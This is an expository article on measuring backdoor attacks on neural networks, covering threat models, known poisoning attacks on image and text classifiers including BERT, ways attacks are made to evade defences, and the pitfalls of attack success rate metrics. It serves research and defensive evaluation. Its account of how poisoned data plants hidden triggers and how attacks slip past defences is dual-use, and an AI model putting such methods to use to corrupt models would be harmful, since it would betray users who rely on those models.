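# Measuring the success, stealth and side effects of backdoor attacks on neural networks

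## What a backdoor attack is and what an evaluation has to show

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but does something the attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern laid over a photograph or an unusual sentence structure. Some papers call a backdoor a trojan. Research on backdoors in deep networks grew quickly from 2017, when many users were outsourcing training to cloud providers or adapting networks they had downloaded. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets* that both practices give an outsider the chance to tamper with the model.

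A small image classifier can illustrate how a backdoor attack works. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as bird, frog, dog and automobile, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 75 training images of frogs, dogs and cars, puts a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". Somebody else then trains a classifier on the whole training set in the usual way. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced this attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant the backdoor. The classifier still labels a picture of a frog correctly, but labels the same picture "bird" when the pattern is added to the corner.

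The network learns this because training rewards it for matching every image to its label. Nothing about a frog helps predict the label "bird", but the corner pattern does, so relying on the pattern is the easiest way to get those 75 images right. In a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign detector, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

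In the example, the answer "bird" is the target behaviour, usually called the target label when the model is a classifier. For a model that generates text, the target behaviour is a payload, such as a particular passage or command. Each altered image, together with its label, is a poisoned sample. A clean reference model has the same design and training recipe but no poison in its data, and it serves as the control. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair on CIFAR-10 in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. Both networks classified 94.7% of the test images correctly, so a user who checked only accuracy could not have told them apart. The poisoned network, with a patch backdoor in 0.3% of its training data (150 images), also gave the target label to 100% of the triggered images.

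### What the attacker can see and change

Every attack comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can change. In the CIFAR-10 example, the attacker can change only a few training images. A high success rate is more worrying when the attacker has so little control than when the attacker runs the whole training process.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) deliberately assumed a weak attacker, an insider who can add a few dozen training samples but knows neither the model's design nor the rest of its training data. They attacked a face-recognition system with about 600,000 images. Adding 57 pictures of faces with a certain pair of purple sunglasses drawn on was enough to make the system identify more than 90% of faces wearing those glasses as the chosen person.

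Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker with far more control, the company that trains the network. It may add samples, change the learning algorithm's settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the network keeps the design the customer asked for. In some runs on handwritten digits, the poisoned training did not converge until they changed the step size and the batch size, which an attacker who only contributes data could not have done.

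*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, separates attacks that only poison data from attacks that also control training, which is now a standard way to classify them. A third kind of attack edits the weights of a finished model. It needs no poisoned samples, so inspecting the training data cannot reveal it.

### False labels and clean labels

The 75 images in the example show frogs and cars but are labelled "bird", which is an obvious weakness. This is false-label poisoning, which many papers call dirty-label. Turner and colleagues tested how easily a careful data owner would catch it. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and looked at the images whose labels fitted worst. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled.

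In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. Adding the trigger and changing nothing else hardly works, because a bird with a pattern in its corner is still recognisable as a bird, and the network can classify it without learning the pattern. When Turner and colleagues marked a quarter of the images in a class this way, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

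They fixed this by slightly distorting each poisoned bird image before adding the trigger, so that the bird was harder to recognise and the network had to rely on the trigger. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) instead changed the trigger, computing a pattern that, to a network, already resembles the typical features of the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection, poisoning 0.05% of the data made the network classify 85.81% of triggered test images as the target class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label methods at the same rate. The attacker also needs less information, since examples of the target class and some loosely related public images are enough.

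### The attacks that recur in the literature

Evaluations repeatedly use a fairly small set of attacks, which differ in the trigger, the labels and how much the attacker controls.

- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, replaces a fixed patch of the image with a pattern and gives the image a false label.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture (a Hello Kitty cartoon, or random noise) faintly into the whole image.
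- WaNet bends the image very slightly, along a smooth warp that is the same for every picture. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, assume an attacker who controls training.
- BppAttack reduces the number of distinct colours and then scatters the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide the change. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, also need control of training, because so slight a trigger is hard to learn from poisoned data alone.
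- Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are versions of the patch and the overlay that Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, built to defeat a family of defences. Poisoned and clean images usually form two separate clusters in a network's internal representations, and these defences look for the split. The attacker blurs it by leaving the true labels on half or more of the triggered training images and by using weaker, more varied triggers in training than at test time.
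- Narcissus is the clean-label attack with a computed trigger.
- Grond is also clean-label, with a faint computed perturbation as its trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, add a training step that prunes the neurons most responsible for the backdoor, so that its effect spreads through the network. The attacker therefore has to control training as well.
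- DFBA edits the weights of a finished network, turning one neuron in each layer except the last into a path for the trigger. It needs no data and no retraining.

Some backdoor triggers are designed for text. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), HiddenKiller paraphrases sentences into a rare structure (a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate), while StyleBkd rewrites them in the style of the Bible or of poetry. Both aim to preserve the original meaning. The experiments in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) also include a text version of BadNets, which inserts rare words.

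### How success and clean accuracy became a pair

Most papers on these attacks report two measures, both in use since 2017. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target behaviour, and the clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who sends out a network design, receives trained weights, and accepts the model only if it reaches a target accuracy on validation images that the trainer has never seen. The attacker therefore has to pass this check and also make the model misbehave on inputs that contain the trigger, so they reported both results next to those of an honestly trained network. One of their backdoors made a digit classifier label triggered images as the next digit up. Its average error on ordinary images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honestly trained network, and it failed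 to give the attacker's intended label on only 0.56% of triggered images.

A few months later, Chen and colleagues used the name "attack success rate" and formally defined it as the probability that the model assigns the target label to a triggered input. They wanted this rate to be high, for example above 90%, while accuracy on clean test data stayed close to that of a model trained without poisoned data. They also measured how often a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, set off the backdoor, a rate that should be 0%.

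The wrong-trigger measurement did not become as routine. Wang and colleagues, for example, judged BppAttack's effectiveness by clean accuracy and success rate, citing earlier practice. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists clean accuracy, any change in it and the attack success rate among the common metrics, but no rate for wrong triggers.

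### What an evaluation has to answer

An evaluation of a backdoor attack should show whether the trigger works, whether the poison is the reason it works, whether the backdoor activates only when intended, what else changed in the model, what resources the attack required, and who could have noticed it. The two metrics usually reported, attack success rate and accuracy on clean inputs, show only whether the trigger works and part of what else changed in the model.

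An evaluation also has to show that the backdoor caused the errors, because a trigger can confuse even a clean network. Only a comparison with a clean reference model can separate the two effects. Gu and colleagues tested a yellow square on traffic signs, in an attack where any wrong answer counted as success. The backdoored network's accuracy on the marked signs fell to 1.3%. But the clean network also did worse on them, classifying 82.0% correctly compared with 90.0% of unmarked signs. The clean network's 18% error rate on marked signs should therefore not be attributed to the poisoning.

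A backdoor that also activates on inputs similar to its trigger is less useful to the attacker and easier to discover by accident. Nguyen and Tran, who used a specific image warp as the trigger, addressed this by also training the network on randomly warped images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the trained network assigned the target label to 99.55% of images with the trigger warp. It correctly classified 93.55% of images with random warps, close to its 94.15% accuracy on unmodified images.

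Average accuracy can also conceal a large loss on one class. When Gu and colleagues used a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. In an extreme case, Turner and colleagues poisoned every training image of a class, and the network came to rely on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the entire class whenever the trigger was missing.

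An attack's requirements include the number of poisoned samples and their share of the data, as well as the attacker's knowledge and access. They also depend on what the attack is meant to achieve. Chen and colleagues needed only 5 poisoned samples to make a single photograph, with small random variations, pass as somebody else, but about ten times as many for an accessory that works on any face.

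Different observers could notice a backdoor attack, and they look at different things. A person checking the training data sees the poisoned samples, while a guard or a content filter sees the triggered input during use. An attacker can vary the trigger between the two. Turner and colleagues trained with a barely visible pattern and attacked with the full one. Wherever the faint pattern had worked more than 20% of the time, the full pattern worked essentially always. An engineer with access to the model can also examine its internal representations and weights, and an attack that escapes one kind of inspection may still be caught by another. Xu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the image or the internal representations left prominent traces in the weights, where defences could find and remove them. Tajalli and colleagues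 compared ten attacks, including Grond, by the size of the traces they leave in the input, representations and weights, and found that no family of attacks did best on all three.

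## Computing attack success rate and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is a simple proportion:

clean accuracy = correctly classified clean inputs ÷ all clean inputs

The attack success rate (ASR) needs one more decision, because some test inputs already belong to the class the attacker is aiming for. If the target label is "bird", a model that labels a triggered picture of a bird "bird" has simply given the right answer. The evaluator should therefore count only inputs from other classes:

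ASR = triggered inputs that get the target label ÷ all triggered inputs, using only inputs whose true label is not the target

Let f be the model, x an input with true label y, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the target label. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with y ≠ t for which f(T(x)) = t. On CIFAR-10 with "bird" as the target, we compute it by adding the trigger to every test image that isn't a bird and measuring the share that the model classifies as "bird".

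1. Take the 10,000 test images and measure clean accuracy on all of them.
2. Remove the 1,000 birds, which leaves 9,000 images.
3. Add the trigger to each of these, exactly as the attacker would when using the backdoor.
4. Count how often the model answers "bird". If it does so 8,532 times, the ASR is 94.8%.

Small differences in the third step can change the result a lot. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated FLIP, a published attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels of 1,500 training images. With a small patch as the trigger, their clean accuracy was 89.94%, almost identical to the published 89.91%, but their ASR was 32.4% instead of 99.9%. They had put the patch in one corner of the image, while the published experiment put it in all four.

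### Why the target class has to come out

Including target-class images when computing the ASR can make a useless trigger look like a weak attack. For example, if the target class is "bird" and the trigger has no effect, a clean network that classifies 94.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly labels 947 of the 1,000 birds "bird". It also misclassifies 5.3% of the other 9,000 images, or 477, and if these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, 53 of them are "bird". The ASR is then 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%, with the birds included, and 53 out of 9,000, or about 0.6%, without them.

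The distortion shrinks as the attack gets stronger. A backdoor that works on half of the other images scores about 55% with the birds included, while one that works on every image scores 100% with or without them. Whether to include the birds therefore matters most for weak attacks and for measuring what remains of an attack after a defence. The distortion also depends on the number of classes, since a trigger that does nothing would score about 50% on two balanced classes but 1% on a hundred.

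Published definitions of ASR differ on whether to count test samples that already belong to the target class. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) excludes them, whereas the formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues covers the whole test set. The results of failed attacks sometimes suggest which rule a study followed. In the experiments of Tajalli and colleagues, three failed attacks on Imagenette, a ten-class image collection, scored between 0.6% and 1.8%. In *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also used a ten-class image set, on which six attacks with a nearly transparent trigger scored between 11.2% and 12.0%. An attack that failed on 100 classes scored 1.0%. One would expect these values if the Imagenette tests left out the target class and the TrojanZoo tests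 kept it. An ASR of 11% in one study and 1% in another may therefore both mean that the attack failed completely.

Unbalanced classes make the problem much worse. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attacked models trained on tabular data, including a credit-card dataset in which 99.8% of the rows belong to one class. If that class is the target and its rows stay in the test, a trigger that does nothing scores about 99.8%. They do not specify in their formula that these rows are excluded, so their success rates of 99.8% to 100% for this target are weak evidence by themselves. The results for the rare class are much more convincing, because a trigger that does nothing would score about 0.2% and most of their attacks exceeded 99%.

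### Why neither figure means much alone

A successful backdoor attack needs both a high ASR and high clean accuracy. If the target class is "bird" and 10% of the test images are birds, a model that labels every image "bird" has an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of only 10%. A model without a backdoor can have excellent clean accuracy, but its ASR is close to zero because the trigger has little effect on its predictions.

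An attacker can also trade clean accuracy for a higher attack success rate, for example by putting more triggered samples into the training data. Pang and colleagues varied the share of triggered samples for several attacks while keeping the loss of clean accuracy within 3 percentage points. In every case the attacker could raise the success rate a lot for a small loss of accuracy, but some attacks lost less accuracy than others for the same gain. A single pair of figures shows only one point on this trade-off curve, and a comparison at another point might favour a different attack.

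The ASR also doesn't measure how confident the model is when it predicts the target label. In one of their tests, an attack called ESB, which adds a trigger-recognising module to the network, succeeded on 100% of triggered images with an average confidence of 0.50. IMC, which optimises the trigger and the model together, succeeded on 98.4% with an average confidence of 1.0. In a system that acts only on confident predictions, IMC would probably do more damage despite its lower ASR.

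Studies of defences often leave out clean accuracy. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. In its experiments on CIFAR-100, two defences, AIBD and Metasift, lowered the ASR of the Narcissus attack but also pushed clean accuracy into single digits. A classifier this inaccurate mislabels most inputs, so its low ASR doesn't show that the defence repaired it.

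### Attacks with other goals

The basic formula assumes that all classes share one target label. Some attacks use a different target for each class. For example, Gu and colleagues made a digit classifier label each digit as the next one up. For these attacks, the evaluator compares the model's prediction for each triggered image with the target for that image's class. The evaluator doesn't need to exclude any images, because the target is never the true label.

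Other backdoors work only on a chosen source class. Dey and Islam tested a version of FLIP meant to make a network classify trucks as deer, so they calculated the ASR on the 1,000 test images of trucks and got 99.7%. If they had divided by all 9,000 images that are not deer, even a perfect attack on trucks would have scored only about 11%. Scores for different pairs of classes are hard to compare without a clean model as a control, since a network trained on clean labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

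The choice of target class can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack worked well for only about half of the CIFAR-10 classes. *Checkerboard* (2026) tests another clean-label attack on all ten classes and reports an average ASR of 93.04% with 20 poisoned images per target. An average like this is more informative than the result for one class, but the individual results are still needed to show whether the attack worked poorly for any target.

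An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer. *BadBone* (2026) uses ASR only for targeted attacks and measures untargeted ones with a separate misclassification rate, the share of triggered images that the model does not assign their original label. This rate includes the model's ordinary mistakes, so a trigger that has no effect on a model with 94.7% accuracy would still score 5.3%.

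*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) removes these mistakes by testing only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly before the trigger is added. For an untargeted attack, the ASR is then the share of those inputs that the model misclassifies once the trigger is added, so a trigger with no effect scores zero. However, this makes the test set depend on the model. On Tiny-ImageNet, where a typical classifier in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments was about 59% accurate, the rule would discard roughly four images in ten, including many of the harder ones. The rule also does not separate the backdoor's effect from errors that the same trigger would cause in a clean model.

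BackdoorBench adds a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that still get their true label. If the evaluator has excluded inputs whose true label is the target, no input can count towards both robust accuracy and ASR, so the two add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of inputs that get some other wrong label. For example, if a defence cuts the ASR to 5% and robust accuracy is 60%, the model still gives some other wrong label to 35% of the triggered images. When Wu and colleagues compared defences on four datasets, this remainder was smallest on CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, and largest on Tiny-ImageNet, with 200. Restoring the true label was evidently harder than suppressing the target, especially when there were many classes.

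### Counting success in object detection and segmentation

An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so an evaluator has to decide what to count. *BadDet* (2022) counts boxes whose confidence and intersection over union with the reference box are both above 0.5. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The calculation depends on the attacker's goal. If the trigger is meant to make the model detect an object that is not there, the ASR is the number of false target-class boxes that appear on triggers divided by the number of triggers. If it is meant to change an object's class, the ASR is the number of boxes that switch to the target class divided by the number of boxes from other classes. If it is meant to hide objects of the target class, the ASR is the share of their boxes that vanish. In this last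 case, the evaluation must include the target class because its objects are the ones under attack.

*DETOUR* (2026) counts images instead. A targeted misclassification succeeds if at least one box in the image gets the attacker's class, whereas a targeted disappearance succeeds only if the detector misses every object of the chosen class. Counting boxes and counting images can give very different ASRs. Suppose an image has five cars and the attack has an independent 50% chance of working on each. Counting boxes gives an ASR of 50% on average. Counting images gives 97% if one success is enough and 3% if all five have to succeed.

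*CIS-BA* (2025) defines the ASR as the share of video frames containing the trigger in which the detector misclassifies or misses a person. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand separate photographs.

Detectors can also give one object two labels. *BadDet+* (2026) points out that a misclassification attack counts as successful when the detector finds the target class, even if it also finds the object under its true class. A car labelled both "car" and "person" therefore counts as a success, although the car has not disappeared from the detector's output. The same study criticises the use of mean average precision, a summary of detection quality across a dataset, to judge disappearance attacks, because duplicate boxes, poorly placed boxes or confused classes can lower the score without any object disappearing.

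Segmentation models label every pixel, so attack success is measured over pixels instead of whole images. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) defines the ASR as the share of victim-class pixels in triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. It also reports mean intersection over union, which compares the predicted and true regions for each class and averages the results, for the other pixels of triggered images and for clean images. The score on triggered images shows whether an attack that relabels cars as road also causes errors on the buildings and pedestrians around them. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports the same three measures for different pairs of victim and target classes.

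The target-class problem also arises in segmentation. One attack in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* (2021) aims to make the model label every pixel "wall". If 40% of a scene is already wall and the model labels those pixels correctly, counting all pixels would give an ASR of 40% even if the attack had no effect. The study therefore calculates the ASR only on pixels whose intended label differs from their true one.

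### Text triggers that appear more than once

The basic formula still works for text classifiers, but the attacker can insert a trigger word several times. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, argued that an ASR for a fixed number of insertions can mislead. One insertion may almost never change the label of a long document, while many insertions may always change the label of a short one, so either result could reflect text length more than the strength of the backdoor. For models that write free text, evaluators must also decide which outputs count as the payload.

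One proposed measure is the smallest number of trigger insertions that changes the model's prediction to the trigger's class. It covers only texts that the model does not already place in that class, which is another form of the exclusion rule. With five short triggers, the attack introduced with this measure needed an average of 1.00 insertion on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 6.17 on Ling-Spam, a set of much longer emails. RIPPLES, an earlier attack, also needed 1.00 on SST-2. On the longer film reviews in IMDB, RIPPLES needed 4.03 and the newer attack needed 1.53, a difference that a test on short sentences alone would have missed.

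To show how conspicuous the insertions are, Shen and colleagues also measured the share of the text they take up:

trigger share = number of insertions × trigger length ÷ text length

The trigger "uw" needed 1.07 insertions on average in Amazon reviews and took up about 1% of the text. "Heterogenous" needed 3.12 and took up 11%.

The success of a text trigger depends on where it is inserted as well as how many times. In a backdoored model that other researchers had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a mathematical symbol had an ASR of 98.7% when it was placed at the beginning of the text. When the same symbol was inserted at random positions, it took 4.38 insertions on average to change the label. A text trigger's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the number of insertions, their positions and the length of the texts.

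### Sampling error and variation between training runs

A test set is a sample of the inputs a model might receive, so a different test set would give a slightly different result. The standard error estimates how much the result typically varies between samples. For a rate p measured on n independent inputs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 94.5% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from roughly 94.0% to 95.0%. Ranges computed this way contain the true accuracy in about 95% of tests.

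In Tajalli and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the clean network was 94.7% accurate, and a network with a patch backdoor in 5% of its training data was 94.5% accurate. This drop of 0.2 points could be due to chance. Because both networks classified the same images, a more precise comparison would count only the images that exactly one of them got right. Suppose there were 400 of these, with the clean network right on 210 and the backdoored one on 190. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √400 = 20 images, which is the difference here. This result would not show that the backdoor reduced accuracy, but it would not rule out a small reduction.

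Attack success rates (ASRs) are often computed from fewer inputs. At an ASR of 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 9,000 images, 1.6 points with the 1,000 images of one source class, and 5 points with 100 images. Pang and colleagues used 100 triggered images per model but trained ten models for each setting, so their averages vary less than any one model's score.

The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero when the measured ASR is exactly 100%. If an attack succeeds in all n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 images is therefore compatible with a true ASR as low as 97%, while a perfect score on 9,000 images puts the true ASR above 99.9%.

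Attack success rate and clean accuracy can change when the model is retrained, and a larger test set does not measure this variation. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, and the attacker often picks the samples to poison at random. Wu and colleagues found large fluctuations when they repeated the evaluation of an attack, and attributed them to this random choice of samples. In their tests, different ways of choosing the samples gave clearly different success rates when 1% of the data was poisoned, but mostly similar ones at 10%. Attacks that poison very little data may therefore need more repeated runs.

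An evaluator can measure this variation by repeating the training with new seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Dey and Islam did this three times for FLIP's attack on dogs and cats, after using a defence that deletes suspicious training images. The average ASR was 24.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. The sampling error for 1,000 test images at that rate is about 1.4 points, but this estimates how much the ASR would vary with other pictures of dogs, not how much it varies between trained models. Dey and Islam changed the training seeds but kept the same altered labels, so the standard deviation leaves out any variation from the attacker's choice of samples.

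Three runs are also very few. If results vary between runs in a roughly normal way, a 95% confidence interval for the average ASR runs from about 18% to 31%. That is precise enough to distinguish this defence from SPECTRE, which left an average ASR of 51.3%, but not for fine comparisons. Dey and Islam also compared two close variants of their own defence, which left ASRs of 25.7% and 23.0%, and described the first as slightly worse. The 2.7-point gap is about the size of the variation between runs, so it could easily be chance.

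Odd results are hard to explain without repeated runs. When Tajalli, Koffas and Picek attacked a model called Saint on census data, aiming for one of the two labels, the ASR was about 92%, 93%, 79% and 96% with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. More poison is unlikely to have weakened the attack at 5% and strengthened it again at 10%. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation, since even 1,000 test rows would give a standard error of only about 1.3 points. An unlucky training run seems more plausible, and repeating the 5% experiment with several seeds would test this.

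## Subtracting the errors a clean model makes too

Repeating the training with new seeds shows how much the ASR varies, but not how much of it the poison caused. Some triggers also mislead a model that has never seen any poison, as the yellow square on traffic signs did in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. An evaluator can measure this with a control experiment:

1. Train a clean reference model alongside the backdoored one.
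2. Give both models exactly the same triggered test inputs, again leaving out the target class.
3. Count how often each model gives the target label.

The clean model has no backdoor, so its rate shows how often the triggered inputs would have produced the attacker's answer anyway.

### Results for text classifiers

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran this control on two attacks with inconspicuous triggers. One was StyleBkd, the style-rewriting attack that Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mind the Style of Text!*, and the other was the syntax attack HiddenKiller. They added the word-insertion version of BadNets for comparison. These are some of their results for BERT, a language model widely used for classifying text:

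| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, poisoned model | ASR, clean model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 90.04% | 88.55% | 1.5 |
| Poetry style | SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.35% | 79.45% | 13.9 |
| Rare syntax | SST-2 | 98.18% | 25.46% | 72.7 |
| Rare syntax | OLID (offensive language) | 99.19% | 3.76% | 95.4 |
| Inserted word | SST-2 | 100% | 8.92% | 91.1 |

On the hate-speech data, the attack is meant to make a classifier label hateful posts as harmless. Rewriting the posts as poetry did this almost as well on clean models. Across four styles and three networks, the ASR was only 0.2 to 4.6 points higher on the poisoned models than on the clean ones. Some of these gaps could be chance, because the test set has only 1,999 posts. Even if all of them counted towards the ASR, the difference between two independent rates near 90% would have a standard error of about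 1 point.

With the syntax trigger, the clean BERT's error rate was about 25% on film reviews but only 4% on offensive language. On the same film reviews, a clean LSTM, an older type of network, reached 47.59%. An evaluator therefore has to measure a trigger's clean-model error rate separately for each dataset and model.

The clean model's rate also includes its ordinary mistakes. In the experiments of Qi, Chen and colleagues, a clean BERT misclassified 8.3% of unmodified SST-2 sentences, so the inserted word probably caused little of the 8.92% rate measured with it. Running the clean model on the same texts without the trigger would show how much the word contributed. Subtracting the backdoored model's own rate on trigger-free inputs instead can remove behaviour that occurs without the trigger, but it can't show whether the trigger would also mislead a clean model. For example, one poisoned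 model in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) obeyed 18% of harmful prompts without a trigger, and this subtraction would remove that 18%.

### Why a clean model gives the attacker's answer

Shen, Jiang and colleagues identified two causes. The first is that rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and any classifier is unreliable on such text. To find it, they used a language model to measure how improbable each sentence was, and flagged 21.1% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry.

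The second cause is that rewriting sometimes changes the true label. One of their rewritten reviews reads "this is the great work of polanski". If the original review was negative and the attacker's target is "positive", a model that correctly labels this sentence positive still counts toward the ASR as a successful attack.

Odd text alone can't explain the result for poetry on SST-2. Even if the clean BERT had misclassified every flagged review in addition to making its usual 8% of errors, about 50 of the 79 percentage points would remain unexplained. Changed labels would have to account for most of those points, but Shen, Jiang and colleagues list only four examples of changed labels and don't estimate how common they are.

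There is some evidence that changed labels are common. Qi, Chen and colleagues also used style rewriting to attack clean models, and asked people to judge 200 rewritten film reviews that had changed a model's answer. They judged that only 49.5% still expressed the original sentiment. Reviews with a changed sentiment were probably over-represented, because the sample included only successful attacks.

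*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used an automatic score to measure how similar in meaning triggered film reviews were to the originals. It also trained a BERT model with every poisoned sample removed, as a clean reference. Reviews with inserted words scored 93 for similarity, and the clean model gave 12% of them the target label. The figures were 84 and 15% for inserted sentences, 66 and 32% for rewritten syntax, and 59 and 29% for rewritten style. The two rewriting triggers thus had lower similarity and higher clean-model rates than the two insertion triggers, as one would expect if part of the cause was that triggers changed the true labels of some reviews.

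A third possible cause is that clean training data already links the trigger to the target label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares backdoors to shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data. For example, models that judge whether two sentences contradict each other often learn to answer "contradiction" whenever they see "no" or "never". If an attacker chose "never" as the trigger and "contradiction" as the target, a clean model would already give the attacker's answer much of the time.

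The control measures the combined effect of these causes but can't separate them. To help separate them, the evaluator can check the labels of the triggered texts and drop those whose true label has become the target. *BITE* (2022), which introduces another text attack, includes such a check, called label consistency, among its four measures of poisoned data.

### Conflicting measurements of the style attack

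The two studies report similar clean-model rates for the syntax trigger on SST-2, at 25% and 32%. For the style trigger, however, Shen, Jiang and colleagues found rates of 79% to 85% for BERT, while Cui and colleagues found 29%. Cui and colleagues' poisoned model had an ASR of 77.30%, so the poison added about 48 points, compared with roughly 6 to 15 in the other study.

The higher figures are also hard to reconcile with the attack on clean models by Qi, Chen and colleagues. On AG's News, a collection of news items on four topics, they could try up to 50 rewritings of each text in five styles, counting any wrong topic as a success, and they succeeded against BERT 58% of the time. Shen, Jiang and colleagues report that a single style made a clean BERT choose one particular wrong topic 82% to 87% of the time, although this should be harder. The two studies are easier to reconcile on hate speech,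 where the 50-try attack succeeded 51% of the time. That figure covers both hateful and harmless posts, and rewriting might often make a hateful post look harmless but rarely the reverse.

The comparison itself may also be flawed. For the Bible style, the poisoned-model rates that Shen, Jiang and colleagues report match those that Qi, Chen and colleagues had already published, to two decimal places, in all nine combinations of dataset and network. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree this closely, so the later study probably reused the published figures. If so, the clean and poisoned models may have been tested on different rewritings of the texts, which the control is supposed to prevent.

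Even at 29%, more than a third of the style attack's apparent success would have occurred without any poison, so the control is worth running regardless of the higher figures.

### The attack success rate difference

Shen, Jiang and colleagues turned the control into a metric, the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|

Both rates come from the same triggered test set. The vertical bars make the result non-negative, which hides whether the poisoned model's rate was higher or lower than the clean model's. This matters when ASRD is used to judge defences, as in their study, where a lower value counted as better.

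Their own defence, Trigger Breaker, shuffles the words in sentences and blends pairs of training examples. It reduced the ASRD of the poetry attack on SST-2 from 13.90 to 1.89 points. If the clean model's rate was still 79.45%, the defended model gave the attacker's answer to either 77.6% or 81.3% of the triggered texts, and the ASRD doesn't show which. A defence that cut the rate to 40% would have an ASRD of 39 points and look much worse, although the attack would succeed about half as often. Reporting the difference with its sign, next to both models' rates, avoids this problem.

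A high clean-model rate also limits how large the difference can be. With the clean BERT at 79.45%, even a perfect backdoor could add only 20.55 points. The poetry attack added 13.9 of them, so it achieved about 68% of the possible increase:

share of remaining room = (poisoned ASR − clean ASR) ÷ (100% − clean ASR)

The difference (ASRD) measures how much the poison raised the success rate across all triggered texts. The share estimates how often the backdoor works on texts where the trigger alone would have failed. On SST-2, the share is 98% for the syntax attack and 100% for the inserted word, although their ASRDs are 73 and 91 points.

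The share is correct only if the poisoned model gives the target label to every text that the clean model gives it to. Suppose there are 1,000 triggered texts, and the clean model assigns 795 of them to the target while the poisoned model assigns 934. If the 934 include all of the 795, the backdoor changed the answer on 139 of the remaining 205 texts, or 68%. But if the poisoned model gives another answer on 40 of the 795, the backdoor changed the answer on 179 of the 205, or 87%. An evaluator who has saved both models' answers can avoid the assumption by counting the texts that switched to the target label.

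The share also becomes unstable when the clean model's error rate is already so high that the attack can add little to it. On the hate-speech data, the share is 13% for the poetry style, but one more percentage point of ASR for the poisoned model would raise it to about 22%.

### Whether the cause matters to an attacker

The plain ASR is the relevant figure for estimating the harm that triggered inputs could do, since an attacker who wants hateful posts to get past a filter doesn't care why the filter fails. But if rewriting a post works 88.55% of the time on a clean model, the attacker has little reason to poison the training data, which requires access and risks discovery. The defender would also need a different response, since removing the poison would barely help.

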